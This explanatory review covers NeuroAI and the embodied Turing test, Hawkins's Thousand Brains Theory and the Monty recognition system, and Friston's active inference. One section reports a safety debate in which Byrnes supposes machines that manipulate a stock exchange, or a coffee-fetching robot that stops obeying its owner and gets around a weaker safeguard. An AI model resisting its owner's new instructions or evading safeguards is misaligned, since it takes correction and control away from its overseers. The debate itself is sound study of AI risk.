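# NeuroAI, the Thousand Brains Theory and active inference as routes to general AI

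## The NeuroAI argument and the embodied Turing test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of tasks a person can. Most of the effort to build it goes into large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that engineers train mainly to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Companies have improved LLMs largely by scaling, which means using bigger networks, more data and more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether this approach will lead to AGI or whether brains have something necessary that it lacks.

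Those who think something is missing often point to world models, which are internal models that predict what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to gain reward by planning with such a model, trying out actions in it before taking one. In model-free reinforcement learning, the system learns to repeat actions that have brought reward, without predicting what will happen next.

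Three programmes look to the brain for what AI lacks. NeuroAI, the broadest, looks for principles in brains that could improve AI and uses AI to study brains. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador is a leading advocate. The Thousand Brains Theory, a more specific proposal from Numenta co-founder Jeff Hawkins, treats the cortex as many copies of one learning unit. Active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, derives perception and action from a single mathematical principle, and the company VERSES AI tried to build products on it. The programmes' supporters overlap. NeuroAI's manifesto, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Communications* in 2023), has 27 authors, including Hawkins as well as Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the deep learning on which LLMs rest, but not Friston.

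### The case for starting with animals

Zador and colleagues begin the manifesto by tracing convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image and pass the results up through layers, to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats. They trace reinforcement learning to studies of how animals behave and how their neurons fire as they learn from reward. Neuroscience has helped AI before, they reason, so it will probably help again. They regret that the two fields now exchange ideas far less than they once did, and that what AI still takes from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings.

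The roboticist Hans Moravec called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and held that it depends on much older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge, which links what an animal senses to how it moves. Zador and colleagues agree, and argue that adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from few observations already exist in some form in circuits that have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

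They conclude from this that most of the work of building general AI is matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals, and that the step from there to human level is much smaller. They consider this good news because neuroscientists already have large and growing datasets on rats, mice and monkeys.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. The argument assumes that the longer evolution took to produce an ability, the harder it will be to engineer, but engineers have a library of human writing to learn from, which evolution lacked. It also assumes that all thought must arise the way human thought did. Even if abstract reasoning depends on sensorimotor skill in every animal that has it, engineers may be able to build it another way.

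### How much AI owes to the brain

The historical premise holds up best for convolutional networks. Hubel and Wiesel published their findings in 1962, Kunihiko Fukushima turned the layered scheme into an artificial network in 1980, and LeCun and others later made such networks learn. The record for reinforcement learning is more mixed. Its founders drew on the psychology of animal learning, but in its best-known link to neurons, the algorithm came before the neuroscience. Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988, and Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used it in 1997 to explain the firing of dopamine neurons.

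The argument is sharpest over attention, the central operation of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. For each word or word fragment, a transformer scores the relevance of the others in the text, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to blend information from the words. In the manifesto, Zador and colleagues wrote only that attention in the brain had "loosely inspired" this operation. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) later made a stronger claim in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, that transformer attention draws on the cortical principle that a brain must give its processing resources selectively to relevant inputs.

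The evidence favours the weaker wording. There is some line of descent, since in 2010 Hugo Larochelle and Geoffrey Hinton built a network that took in images through a series of glimpses, much as an eye does. But when Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced attention into machine translation, they were solving an engineering problem. Earlier networks had compressed each sentence, however long, into a fixed-length list of numbers. A standard transformer also saves little computation by attending, since it computes scores for whole texts at a time. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in a longer report also called *NeuroAI and Beyond*, describe attention as akin to processes in the cortex, yet list its dense matrix multiplications among the ways LLMs depart from biology.

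Sutton also made the best-known objection to the whole approach. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps for a while, but progress then stalls, and a more general method eventually wins because it can use ever cheaper computing power. In chess, massive search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical learning beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton advised building in only general methods of search and learning and letting the machine discover the rest. On this view, a circuit copied from the brain is another form of expert knowledge that general methods will make redundant as computing power grows.

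Zador and colleagues defend NeuroAI against the old quip that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They answer that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that airliners aren't meant to achieve bird-level flight, whereas AI does aim at human-level intelligence. Anyone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to study birds. Blake Richards also defends NeuroAI with this comparison, in a statement that Fellous and colleagues print. He argues that birds and planes both have to deal with lift and friction, just as brains and AI systems both have to work out which of their connections deserve credit for a success. Zador and colleagues also describe evolution as an optimisation process that has already run, so studying its products could shorten the search.

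That last reply argues in Sutton's own terms, since evolution is itself a general search on an enormous scale. It does not settle the matter, because NeuroAI still needs a principle from the brain that keeps helping as computing power grows. Convolution looked like one, and Sutton's essay names it among the few built-in ideas that modern networks had kept. Since 2020, however, vision transformers have matched convolutional networks with almost no convolution, given enough training images. This history shows that neuroscience supplied good starting points when computing power was scarce, but it is weaker evidence about what AI will lack now that computing power is plentiful.

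### A Turing test for beavers

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes as intelligent if a human judge, conversing in writing, cannot tell it from a person. Zador and colleagues object that conversation doesn't test most of what animals can do. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes their embodied Turing test if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of the living animal. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

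Zador and colleagues propose to work up to the harder tests in steps that follow evolution, through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. Nearly all animals move towards food and away from threats. More complex skills build on this, such as combining sight with smell, finding the way back to a place, weighing risk against reward and handling objects precisely. The plan relies on biologists' close study of these species, including video tracking that covers much of an animal's natural repertoire, measurements of skeletons, muscles and tendons, and recordings from many brain areas at once. It also relies on fast physics simulators for virtual bodies, and the group wants a shared computing platform on the scale of a particle accelerator or a large telescope. They say that once a system reproduces one species faithfully, adapting it to others, and even to humans, may be straightforward.

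Zador and colleagues do not specify who judges the embodied Turing test, how long it lasts or which behaviours it covers, and they let research groups tailor each test to their own interests, such as motor control, memory or social life. The result depends heavily on those choices. A network that copies recordings of a rat may look like a rat as long as its situation resembles those in the recordings. Zador and colleagues criticise existing AI for failing in situations it has not met before, so a test that addressed this criticism would have to put the artificial animal in an unfamiliar situation.

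### The animals built so far

Researchers have made the most visible progress with imitation learning, in which a network learns by copying an expert, in this case a real animal. Virtual bodies that learn by exploration alone can move in ways that look unnatural, as the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* notes.

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) put an artificial neural network in control of a realistic rat body in a physics simulator. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* describes an earlier version of the body, which has 67 bones, with sizes averaged from seven laboratory rats, and takes 38 motor commands at each step. The team recorded real rats moving freely and used deep reinforcement learning to train the network to reproduce their movements. They then compared the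 network's internal activity with that of neurons in two movement areas of the rats' brains, the motor cortex and part of the striatum. The network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any feature of the rats' movements did. The team took this as a sign that both areas compute the forces needed for an intended movement. A software bug had hidden many usable neurons, and a 2025 correction raised the counts from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, without changing the team's conclusions.

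This result is more about brains than about intelligence, because the virtual rat follows movements a real rat has already made and has no goals of its own. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, has suggested giving it the autonomy to solve tasks like those real rats face.

Simulation of the fruit fly has gone further. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) imaged a female fly under a microscope and built a simulated body with 67 parts and 102 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). They added sticky feet and an approximate model of the air forces on a beating wing. The controller learned to walk from about 64 minutes of recorded movement and to fly from only 43 seconds, split into 216 short trajectories, with another 56 kept for testing. Training took about a billion simulated steps for walking and a hundred million for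 flight.

The simulated fly follows steering commands along paths it has not flown before, and its sharp turns closely match those of real flies, with a small divergence afterwards. Vaxenburg and colleagues then placed a second network above the flight controller, with input from simulated eyes, and it learned to hold its height over bumpy ground and steer along a winding trench. The method matters as much to the NeuroAI argument as the result, because the team used model-free reinforcement learning and a generic network, which they did not intend as an exact model of the fly's nerve cord. The data and simulators that Zador and colleagues had asked for proved useful, but the learning owed little to recent neuroscience.

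A more direct test starts from a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them. In early March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. According to Carboncopies, the chief executive then seemingly confirmed on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the claim. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. The brain is an existing simulation of about 140,000 simplified neurons. A handful of its output neurons control direction and speed, while controllers that had already learned to walk by imitation produce the walking movements. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each output should affect the body, and they call the fly's visual activity "decorative" because it barely influences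 behaviour.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that about two weeks after the announcement, another group showed a network based on a nematode worm's connectome controlling a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, so if their wiring can move a virtual fly, the trained parts between the wiring and the body must be producing much of the movement.

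One way around this problem is to keep the trained parts and scramble the wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the fly's connectome as the fixed structure of a network, trained the rest, and gave three comparison networks the same training. It measured how far each network deviated from the intended heading.

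| Network | Error, walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error, sharpest turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Real connectome | 4.96° | 8.29° |
| Connectome with shuffled connections | 7.84° | 13.55° |
| Random graph | 12.11° | 125.36° |
| Ordinary multilayer network | 6.76° | 13.90° |

The network with the real wiring also learned faster. The comparison was slightly uneven because only the real connectome kept its connection strengths, but a version without them still beat the other three networks. This is the best evidence so far that a brain's wiring can give a controller a useful head start. But ordinary networks already perform this task. The expert that all four networks learned to copy was an ordinary multilayer network, the one from Vaxenburg's fly.

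In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) tested what the wiring does without training. Eon and Jin's group had used maps of the brain alone, which leave out the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. Muñoz Arias simulated two complete nervous systems, one female and one male, each with about 160,000 neurons, and connected them to virtual bodies. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in every run. When something pushed a leg joint, the leg pushed back, and this reflex persisted in almost every case where motors replaced muscles. But neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air until Muñoz Arias added engineered controllers, which the wiring could command but not replace. Such controllers can also make the wiring seem to do more than it does. Muñoz Arias rebuilt another group's fly, which had seemed to navigate by smell thanks to its wiring, and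 found that the navigation came from a hand-written rule to which the network contributed a single number.

No artificial animal has passed an embodied Turing test. The artificial flies that move well learned by imitation, and the one that relies only on a fly's natural wiring falls over.

### Comparing brains as well as behaviour

The embodied Turing test cannot detect whether two systems that behave alike work quite differently inside. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model should also match an animal's internal activity. They consider the match close enough if the model differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another.

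Researchers show the same stimuli to several animals and to the model, and record the responses, X₁, X₂ and so on for the animals and Xₘ for the model. They choose a distance measure, M, and use it to compare each animal with every other animal, M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), and the model with each animal, M(Xₘ, Xᵢ). The model passes if a statistical test cannot tell the two sets of distances apart and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must also pass the test for behaviour.

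Some models already come close to this standard. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal figure in a visual area of the macaque brain and in the mouse visual cortex. In the frontal area of the primate brain they examined, models fall far short. Models also lag in hearing, language and physical understanding. More training data has made models behave more like people without making their internal activity correspondingly more brain-like.

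Poor data make the test easy to pass, a weakness that Feather and colleagues partly concede. With three animals and a symmetrical measure, there are only three distances in each set, and a standard two-sided rank test on so few numbers can never reach the usual 5% threshold, so any model would meet the first condition. They blame the data and recommend recording more neurons and using more stimuli. They also note that a system with superhuman abilities would fail on behaviour, because a judge could easily tell it from a person. The test measures similarity to a brain, and researchers dispute whether such similarity is the way to general intelligence.

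### The 2026 roadmap

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers from neuroscience, AI, robotics and related fields. In the full report, which Fellous and colleagues published in January 2026, the group on embodiment hypothesised that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The computer scientist Christopher Kanan proposed retiring the term AGI, because it now covers both software that does most economically valuable work and machines with human-like minds. Kanan expects machines of the second kind by the mid-2030s, but does not expect LLMs to be among them.

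Zador and colleagues released the shorter paper next, in April, and revised it in October. It names three gaps in current AI (physical action, learning and efficiency) and sets goals for three time horizons.

| Horizon | Simulated brains | Physical action | Learning | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | Coarse copy of a mouse brain | Robots that keep adjusting to loads and terrain, with pain-like reflexes | Several memory systems at different speeds | Phone AI chips reused in robots |
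| 5–10 years | Primate brain | World models that predict the results of actions, tested on real robots | Structured starting points in place of random ones | 3D chips that combine sensing, memory and computing |
| 10–20 years | Human brain and peripheral nerves | Autonomous robots in ordinary human surroundings | Agents that gain knowledge for years without losing any | A supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt |

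The column on simulated brains looks the most optimistic. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as the fly brain that Eon used. In January the five-year goal was a twin based on a fully mapped mouse connectome, but by October it was a coarse-grained one. Zador and colleagues themselves caution that a connectome alone does not produce behaviour, and Muñoz Arias's work on flies supports this.

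The manifesto stressed how many researchers doubted that scaling would be enough, whereas the 2026 paper grants that scaling "may well continue to produce gains" and says that its programme "complements industry's current efforts". In this view, companies refine the present design while NeuroAI prepares the alternatives that the field will need when that design reaches its limits, whether in three years or in fifteen. This position is easier to defend but harder to test, because no particular LLM success counts against it. It also understates how much the two efforts overlap. By the paper's own account, work on world models is well under way, and makers of self-driving cars already pool what their fleets learn.

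## The Thousand Brains Theory and the Monty system

Jeff Hawkins co-signed the NeuroAI manifesto, but his own proposal is far more specific and therefore easier to test. It starts from the neocortex, a folded sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick that covers most of the human brain. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that the whole sheet repeats one basic circuit, the cortical column, and that regions for sight, touch and language differ mainly in what they connect to. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins estimates that a person has about 150,000 columns and suggests what each one does.

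Hawkins holds that a single column of the cortex can learn whole objects. On the usual account of vision, early areas detect edges, later areas combine them into shapes, and only the last areas represent whole objects. A column senses only a small patch of the world at a time, but in Hawkins's view it can learn a whole object because the patch moves. Someone who explores a mug in the dark with one fingertip feels a rim, then a smooth wall, then a handle. A column that receives this input stores each sensation at a location in a reference frame, a coordinate system fixed to the mug. It can then predict what the finger will feel after the next movement.

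Thousands of columns each learn their own model of the mug through different patches of skin and retina, hence the book's title. Long-range connections combine their guesses into a single answer, a process Hawkins calls voting. He uses voting to explain why a person perceives one mug, and why a whole hand recognises it faster than a single finger.

Hawkins extends the idea to abstract thought. If every column works the same way, then columns that deal with ideas must also store them in reference frames, and thinking is a kind of movement between locations in those frames. For a mathematician, the locations might be equations and the movements the operations that turn one equation into another. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) includes this extension in its plans for AI, which also cover language. This is the part of the theory that matters most for general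 AI, and it is also the vaguest. A column can represent a mug in the three dimensions of space, but Hawkins does not explain in detail how it would find suitable dimensions for an idea such as democracy.

### The evidence from the brain

Neuroscientists dispute parts of this, but they accept that the cortex looks broadly similar across regions and that its regions can take on new functions. In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond to touch and language. When Mriganka Sur's group rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, neurons there began to respond to visual patterns.

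But a flexible sheet need not be made of separate units. In their 2005 review "The cortical column: a structure without a function", Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams pointed to the stripes of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, which are among the best-known examples of columns. Some squirrel monkeys have clear stripes and others have almost none, but the difference has no known effect on their sight.

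Hawkins's theory also requires columns to keep track of locations. He proposes that every column has cells that work similarly to grid cells, which fire whenever an animal reaches any of a set of evenly spaced points on the ground. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group reported grid cells in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus and outside the neocortex proper.

In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens scanned people as they imagined a bird whose neck and legs changed length, and found a grid-like signal in the entorhinal cortex and parts of the neocortex. This supports the idea that brains map abstract dimensions much as they map space. But a scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so it cannot show that single columns have their own maps. In 2021 Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported grid cells in the touch area of the rat cortex,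 but these tracked the rat's location in its enclosure. The theory requires cells that track the location of a paw or whisker on an object, and the evidence for those is still indirect.

### How Monty recognises a mug

Hawkins co-founded the handheld-computer makers Palm and Handspring before founding the research company Numenta in 2005, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*. Numenta developed the theory and in 2024 began recruiting outside researchers for an effort to turn it into software. In 2025 that effort became an independent non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, partly funded by the Gates Foundation.

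The project's open-source system, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reported the first measurements of its performance. In place of cortical columns, Monty has learning modules, programs that do the job Hawkins assigns to columns using ordinary geometry rather than simulated neurons. Monty's successes therefore show that the method works, but not that brains use it.

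A sensor module examines a small patch of the mug through a simulated camera that measures distance and colour. It reports the location of the point at the centre of the patch, its orientation (which way the surface faces and in which directions it curves) and features such as colour. During training, the researchers give the learning module the object's name and rotation. The module stores each report at the matching place in a three-dimensional coordinate system. The finished model is a list of points, and the module can add a point after a single visit. The mug appears in 14 rotations, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube.

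When the module later tries to recognise an object, it keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score, for example "an upside-down mug, with the sensor on the rim, score 3". Recognition has four steps.

1. After the first report, the module goes through the stored points of every object it knows. For each point, it calculates the rotation that would make the stored orientation match the observed one. This gives the starting hypotheses, which can include rotations that never occurred in training.
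2. The sensor moves by some amount v, and the module shifts the location in each hypothesis to match. The new location is x + R⁻¹v, where x is the old location and R⁻¹ undoes the hypothesised rotation. If the mug is upside down, for instance, an upward movement takes the sensor towards the mug's base.
3. The module compares the next report with the points stored near the new location. A matching orientation raises the score and a mismatch lowers it. Colour and other features can raise the score but never lower it, so a mug in an unfamiliar colour still counts as a mug.
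4. The module repeats steps 2 and 3 until one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin. If none does within a limit such as 500 steps, the current leader is Monty's answer.

Some objects, such as a cup without a handle, give identical reports at many rotations, so Monty cannot single out one rotation. When all the leading hypotheses concern one object and the set hardly changes for five steps, Monty classifies the rotations as equivalent. The researchers then score only the one closest to the true rotation. This lowers the measured error somewhat, but they checked that the rotated models overlap almost exactly.

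Much of this is familiar from robotics. Robots have long used particle filters to work out where they are in a building. These filters track many guesses about position and give more weight to those that fit the sensor readings. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, and cite a 2014 humanoid robot that used a particle filter to recognise objects in its hand. Monty is more distinctive in that it works from tiny patches of surface and can share the job among many modules.

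### Choosing where to look, and voting

Suppose the two leading hypotheses are a mug and a soup can. The learning module overlays the two models, aligned at the sensor's estimated location. It then finds the point on the mug that is farthest from any point on the can, which will be on the handle, and directs the motor system to move the sensor there. If the sensor finds a handle, the module rules out the can. The same method can determine a mug's orientation.

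This deliberate movement helped only a little in the tests. A finger-like sensor that followed edges and curves by a fixed rule recognised 95.6% of objects, in a median of 30 steps. When it could also test hypotheses, it recognised 96.4%, in a median of 28 steps. Leadholm and colleagues expect a bigger benefit on harder tasks. Their simulation also made the movement easy, because the sensor jumps straight to its target, whereas a robot would have to plan a path for its arm.

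Voting saves more steps. Suppose one module's sensor is on the rim of the mug and another's is a few centimetres away. For each of its hypotheses, the first module uses the distance and direction between the sensors to work out where on the object the second sensor should be. If that is on the handle, and the second module has a hypothesis that also places its sensor there, the second module's hypothesis gains evidence. The modules must agree on where the mug is and how it is turned, as well as that it is a mug.

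Leadholm and colleagues tested this with a grid of visual patches that moved together, and stopped each trial once two modules had reached a confident answer. As they added modules, Monty needed far fewer steps, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

### The results on 77 household objects

The main tests used 77 objects from a standard robotics collection, including mugs, cutlery and food boxes. Random guessing would be correct about 1.3% of the time.

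| Condition | Objects recognised | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Sensor noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty had not trained with noise, which included random errors of about two millimetres in each location. The last row is the best evidence that Monty relies mainly on shape, but colour matters too, since accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. This may be partly because a matching colour still adds evidence, so painting everything blue supports any hypothesis about an object that really is blue.

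Leadholm and colleagues then compared Monty with vision transformers. To make the conditions more equal, they restricted Monty's sensor to one viewpoint, switched off its hypothesis-testing movements and removed the noise. When each system had seen every object from only one side, Monty named about half of them correctly, compared with about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty reached 88%, though its estimates of rotation were still off by 46° on average. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images named objects about as well as Monty but estimated their rotation less accurately.

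The gap was widest in continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience after deployment without losing earlier knowledge. The researchers presented the objects one at a time and never returned to earlier ones. Monty lost little accuracy over all 77 objects, whereas the pre-trained transformer kept overwriting what it had learned. Monty's training also took about 34,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than training a transformer from scratch, and 528 million times fewer than the pre-trained transformer needed in total.

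Leadholm and colleagues do not claim that Monty is better than every other learning system, and their comparison would not support that claim. Monty's programmers built three-dimensional geometry into it, while the transformers had to learn how an object's appearance changes as it turns. The pre-trained transformer had also learned from colour photographs and had to adjust to a depth channel that the researchers added afterwards. The researchers did not give the transformers altered copies of the training images, a standard remedy when images are scarce, because they wanted both systems to have the same data. But they tuned the transformers carefully and restricted Monty to a single viewpoint, which takes away much of its advantage.

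Monty remembers old objects because it stores each one separately. Leadholm and colleagues argue that its memory is small, with about 4 million stored numbers against the transformer's 86 million, and that each update protects old knowledge by changing only one part of the memory. This explanation is probably right, but it also applies to some systems that are not brain-inspired. Engineers can freeze a pre-trained network and store an average of its output for each new object, which leaves earlier objects untouched. The study did not include such a system.

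The figure of 528 million is also misleading because it includes the computation for pre-training, which developers do once and then spread over many uses. By the study's own method of counting, adapting the pre-trained network to the 77 objects still takes roughly 11,000 times as much computation as training Monty. Monty's advantage is smaller in recognition because it checks its input against every object it knows, so the computation rises in proportion to the number of objects. Leadholm and colleagues hope to reduce this by letting objects share parts.

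A tougher comparison would be with software designed to find objects and their rotations. BOP, a public benchmark for that task, includes objects from the same household collection, and one entry from January 2026 takes an average of 0.012 seconds to process all the objects in an image. *3D Object Perception Transformer* (2026), from the robotics company Intrinsic, describes a transformer that came first in 7 of the 11 tracks of BOP's 2025 challenge. Monty has not been tested against such software, so for now its results support the narrower conclusion that a system with built-in geometry can learn objects from very little data and computing power. Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" warns against relying on built-in knowledge of this kind.

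### What Monty cannot do yet

In the published tests, Monty dealt with one motionless object at a time in a simulator with depth cameras. During training, people had supplied the name and rotation of every object. Leadholm and colleagues list what they left out, including moving objects, objects made of other objects, learning without labels and actions that change the world. Monty also has no language and does no long-term planning.

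Monty can fail even in simpler settings. In *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*, a post on the project's forum, an undergraduate researcher reported that it recognised upright handwritten characters but almost no rotated ones. The set-up may have been at fault, but flat characters also lack the curved surfaces from which Monty infers rotation.

*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) raises the more basic objection that Monty's models do not record the order in which sensations arrived, even though the theory treats perception as a sequence in time. This is arguably a strength when the object is a mug, because Monty can recognise it along a path it has never taken, but order is essential to a melody or to the way a stapler opens and closes.

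The project spent much of 2026 on these gaps. Its April 2026 review reports better models of objects made of parts, a prototype that connects Monty to another physics simulator, and finished code for an ultrasound project meant as a real-world test. It gives no new accuracy figures. A first test set for compositional objects uses mugs and bowls with logos, and tests on whole scenes are still to come. Research meetings the team published up to May covered how to learn classes of objects, cause and effect, and materials that bend.

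At the project's public question session in December 2025, people asked how well Monty would scale, how it would handle abstract thought and how soon it would learn language. The plan for abstract thought and language is still the theory's proposal to store ideas in reference frames, as Monty does with physical objects such as mugs. No experiment has yet tested this plan.

A student at ETH Zurich ran a variant of Monty with 2,500 learning modules, about the number of columns in a cat's cortex, for a master's thesis that the project presented in February 2026. The thesis measured computing speed, so it does not show whether more modules make the system more capable. It found that graphics chips, on which deep learning depends, suit the design poorly because they work best when they can reuse the same numbers many times, and every learning module has its own numbers. The student considers ordinary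 processors good enough for now, but a machine with 200,000 modules, the thesis's figure for the number of columns in a human cortex, would need about 600 terabytes of memory. LLM developers could make their networks bigger on chips that already suited them, but Monty's developers do not have that advantage and do not yet know what a bigger Monty could do.

### Would a machine neocortex be dangerous?

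Hawkins's account of the brain also leads him to dismiss the fear that intelligent machines could wipe out humanity. He calls the neocortex the new brain and the rest the old brain. The new brain learns a model of the world, while the old brain produces hunger, fear and ambition. A machine that copied only the neocortex would have knowledge but no desires, because "a map has no motivations on its own".

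Designers would have to add any drives deliberately, and Hawkins expects them to add safeguards too, much as carmakers fit automatic brakes. He thinks it unlikely that a machine would accept its first instruction but ignore all later ones, and also unlikely that it would gain control of enough resources to defeat every human attempt to stop it. Both would have to happen for a machine to pursue a harmful goal and be unstoppable.

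The division of the brain into old and new parts is contested. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen argued in 2020 that evolution modified parts that all vertebrates share, rather than adding a rational layer on top of a reptile's brain. Crows have no neocortex and still solve hard problems. These points weaken Hawkins's account of the anatomy more than his conclusion, because a machine could still have a world model without drives.

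Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who credits Hawkins with first interesting him in brain-based AI, disputes the conclusion itself in *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. Byrnes agrees that goals are separate from intelligence, but points out that useful machines need goals. Hawkins himself writes that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun. Someone therefore has to build a substitute for the old brain to evaluate the artificial neocortex's plans. Byrnes expects this substitute to be fairly simple, because one that understood the world would need goals of its own, which would raise the same problem again.

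Byrnes sees two ways for a simple judge to fail. Its rule may not match what people want. For example, a machine that runs a company and has to maximise the share price may learn to manipulate the stock exchange. The machine's learned preferences may also diverge from the rule. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book encourages people to use their neocortex to thwart their old brain.

A machine could have a reason to resist its owner even without a special drive to do so. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop listening if it predicts that its owner is about to ask for tea instead, because obeying the new order would prevent it from fetching the coffee. A safeguard much less intelligent than the machine may fail if the machine has a reason to get around it.

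On Numenta's forum, one member called this fearmongering and replied that the brain's motivation comes from the reward and punishment signals that feed its decision-making circuits. That doesn't solve the problem, because designers would still have to decide what to reward. Byrnes is more convincing about machines that act in the world, and Hawkins is more convincing about a model that only answers questions.

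Monty is already slightly more than a map, because its learning modules send goals to the motor system. So far its only goal is to tell objects apart by moving a simulated sensor, which gives it no reason to resist being switched off. Byrnes's objection will apply more strongly if the team gets Monty to choose actions that change its surroundings, as planned.

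## Active inference and the claims of VERSES AI

Hawkins separates the brain's model of the world from the drives that use it, while Karl Friston's theory of active inference combines them. It treats an agent's goals as part of its model, as predictions about what it will sense, and the agent acts to make those predictions come true.

The theory rests on the free-energy principle, Friston's claim that whatever persists behaves as if it were minimising a bound on surprise. Surprise here measures how improbable an observation is under a model. A living fish is nearly always in water, so being on dry land is very surprising for a fish. A fish that keeps its surprise low therefore stays in water, where it can live. Friston applies the same reasoning to cells, brains and anything else that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings.

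### From surprise to free energy

The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the model gives it. Calculating this exactly means adding up the probability of the observation over every possible state of the world. That is usually impractical, as *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which applies active inference to how people read data visualisations, explains. Variational free energy, F, is a substitute that an agent can calculate. It depends on the agent's current belief q, which assigns a probability to each possible state x:

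F = E[ln q(x) − ln p(o, x)] = surprise + the gap between q and the correct belief

E is the average over the agent's belief, and the correct belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives. The gap is never negative, so the free energy F is an upper bound on the surprise.

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an animal notices a smell from the left. The animal would notice this smell 80% of the time if the food were on the left and 20% of the time if the food were on the right. The smell therefore had a probability of 0.5, which gives a surprise of 0.69. If the animal keeps believing the odds are even, its free energy is 0.92. If it changes its belief to 80% left, its free energy falls to 0.69, the same as the surprise. Perception can't reduce free energy any further, but action can, because moving changes what the animal senses next.

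### Choosing between plans

An agent cannot calculate the free energy of observations it has not yet made. Active inference therefore gives each plan a score called expected free energy, G, and favours the plan with the lowest:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences)

The information can be about the present situation, such as where the food is, or about how the world works, such as how reliable a smell is. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) treats these as separate terms.

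Suppose there is no smell, and the agent's preferences give food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1. In natural logarithms, finding food adds 0.11 to the score and finding none adds 2.30. The agent can either wait and then guess a side, or look at a reliable cue and then go to the food. The table leaves out the first step's preference term because it is the same in both plans.

| Plan | Preference term | Information gain | G |
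|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then guess | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Look at the cue, then go | 0.11 | 0.69 | −0.59 |

An agent that guesses finds food half the time, which gives the average of 1.20. It also learns as much about the food's location as it would from the cue, but too late to use it, so it does better by looking at the cue first.

However, both plans gain the same information, so information gain doesn't affect the choice. An ordinary reward-maximiser that plans ahead would also look first, because looking gets it food every time instead of half the time. The two kinds of agent differ when information is useless for getting reward. If a closed box is equally likely to hold a black or a white marble, and the marble has nothing to do with food, opening the box still improves an active-inference agent's score by 0.69, while a reward-maximiser gains nothing.

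Such curiosity can help an agent in an unfamiliar world, where it cannot work out in advance which facts will matter. Monty also chooses informative movements, and reinforcement learning researchers have often added a bonus for gaining information to their systems. Supporters of active inference claim an advantage over both because their bonus follows from the free-energy principle, whereas others add one because it helps.

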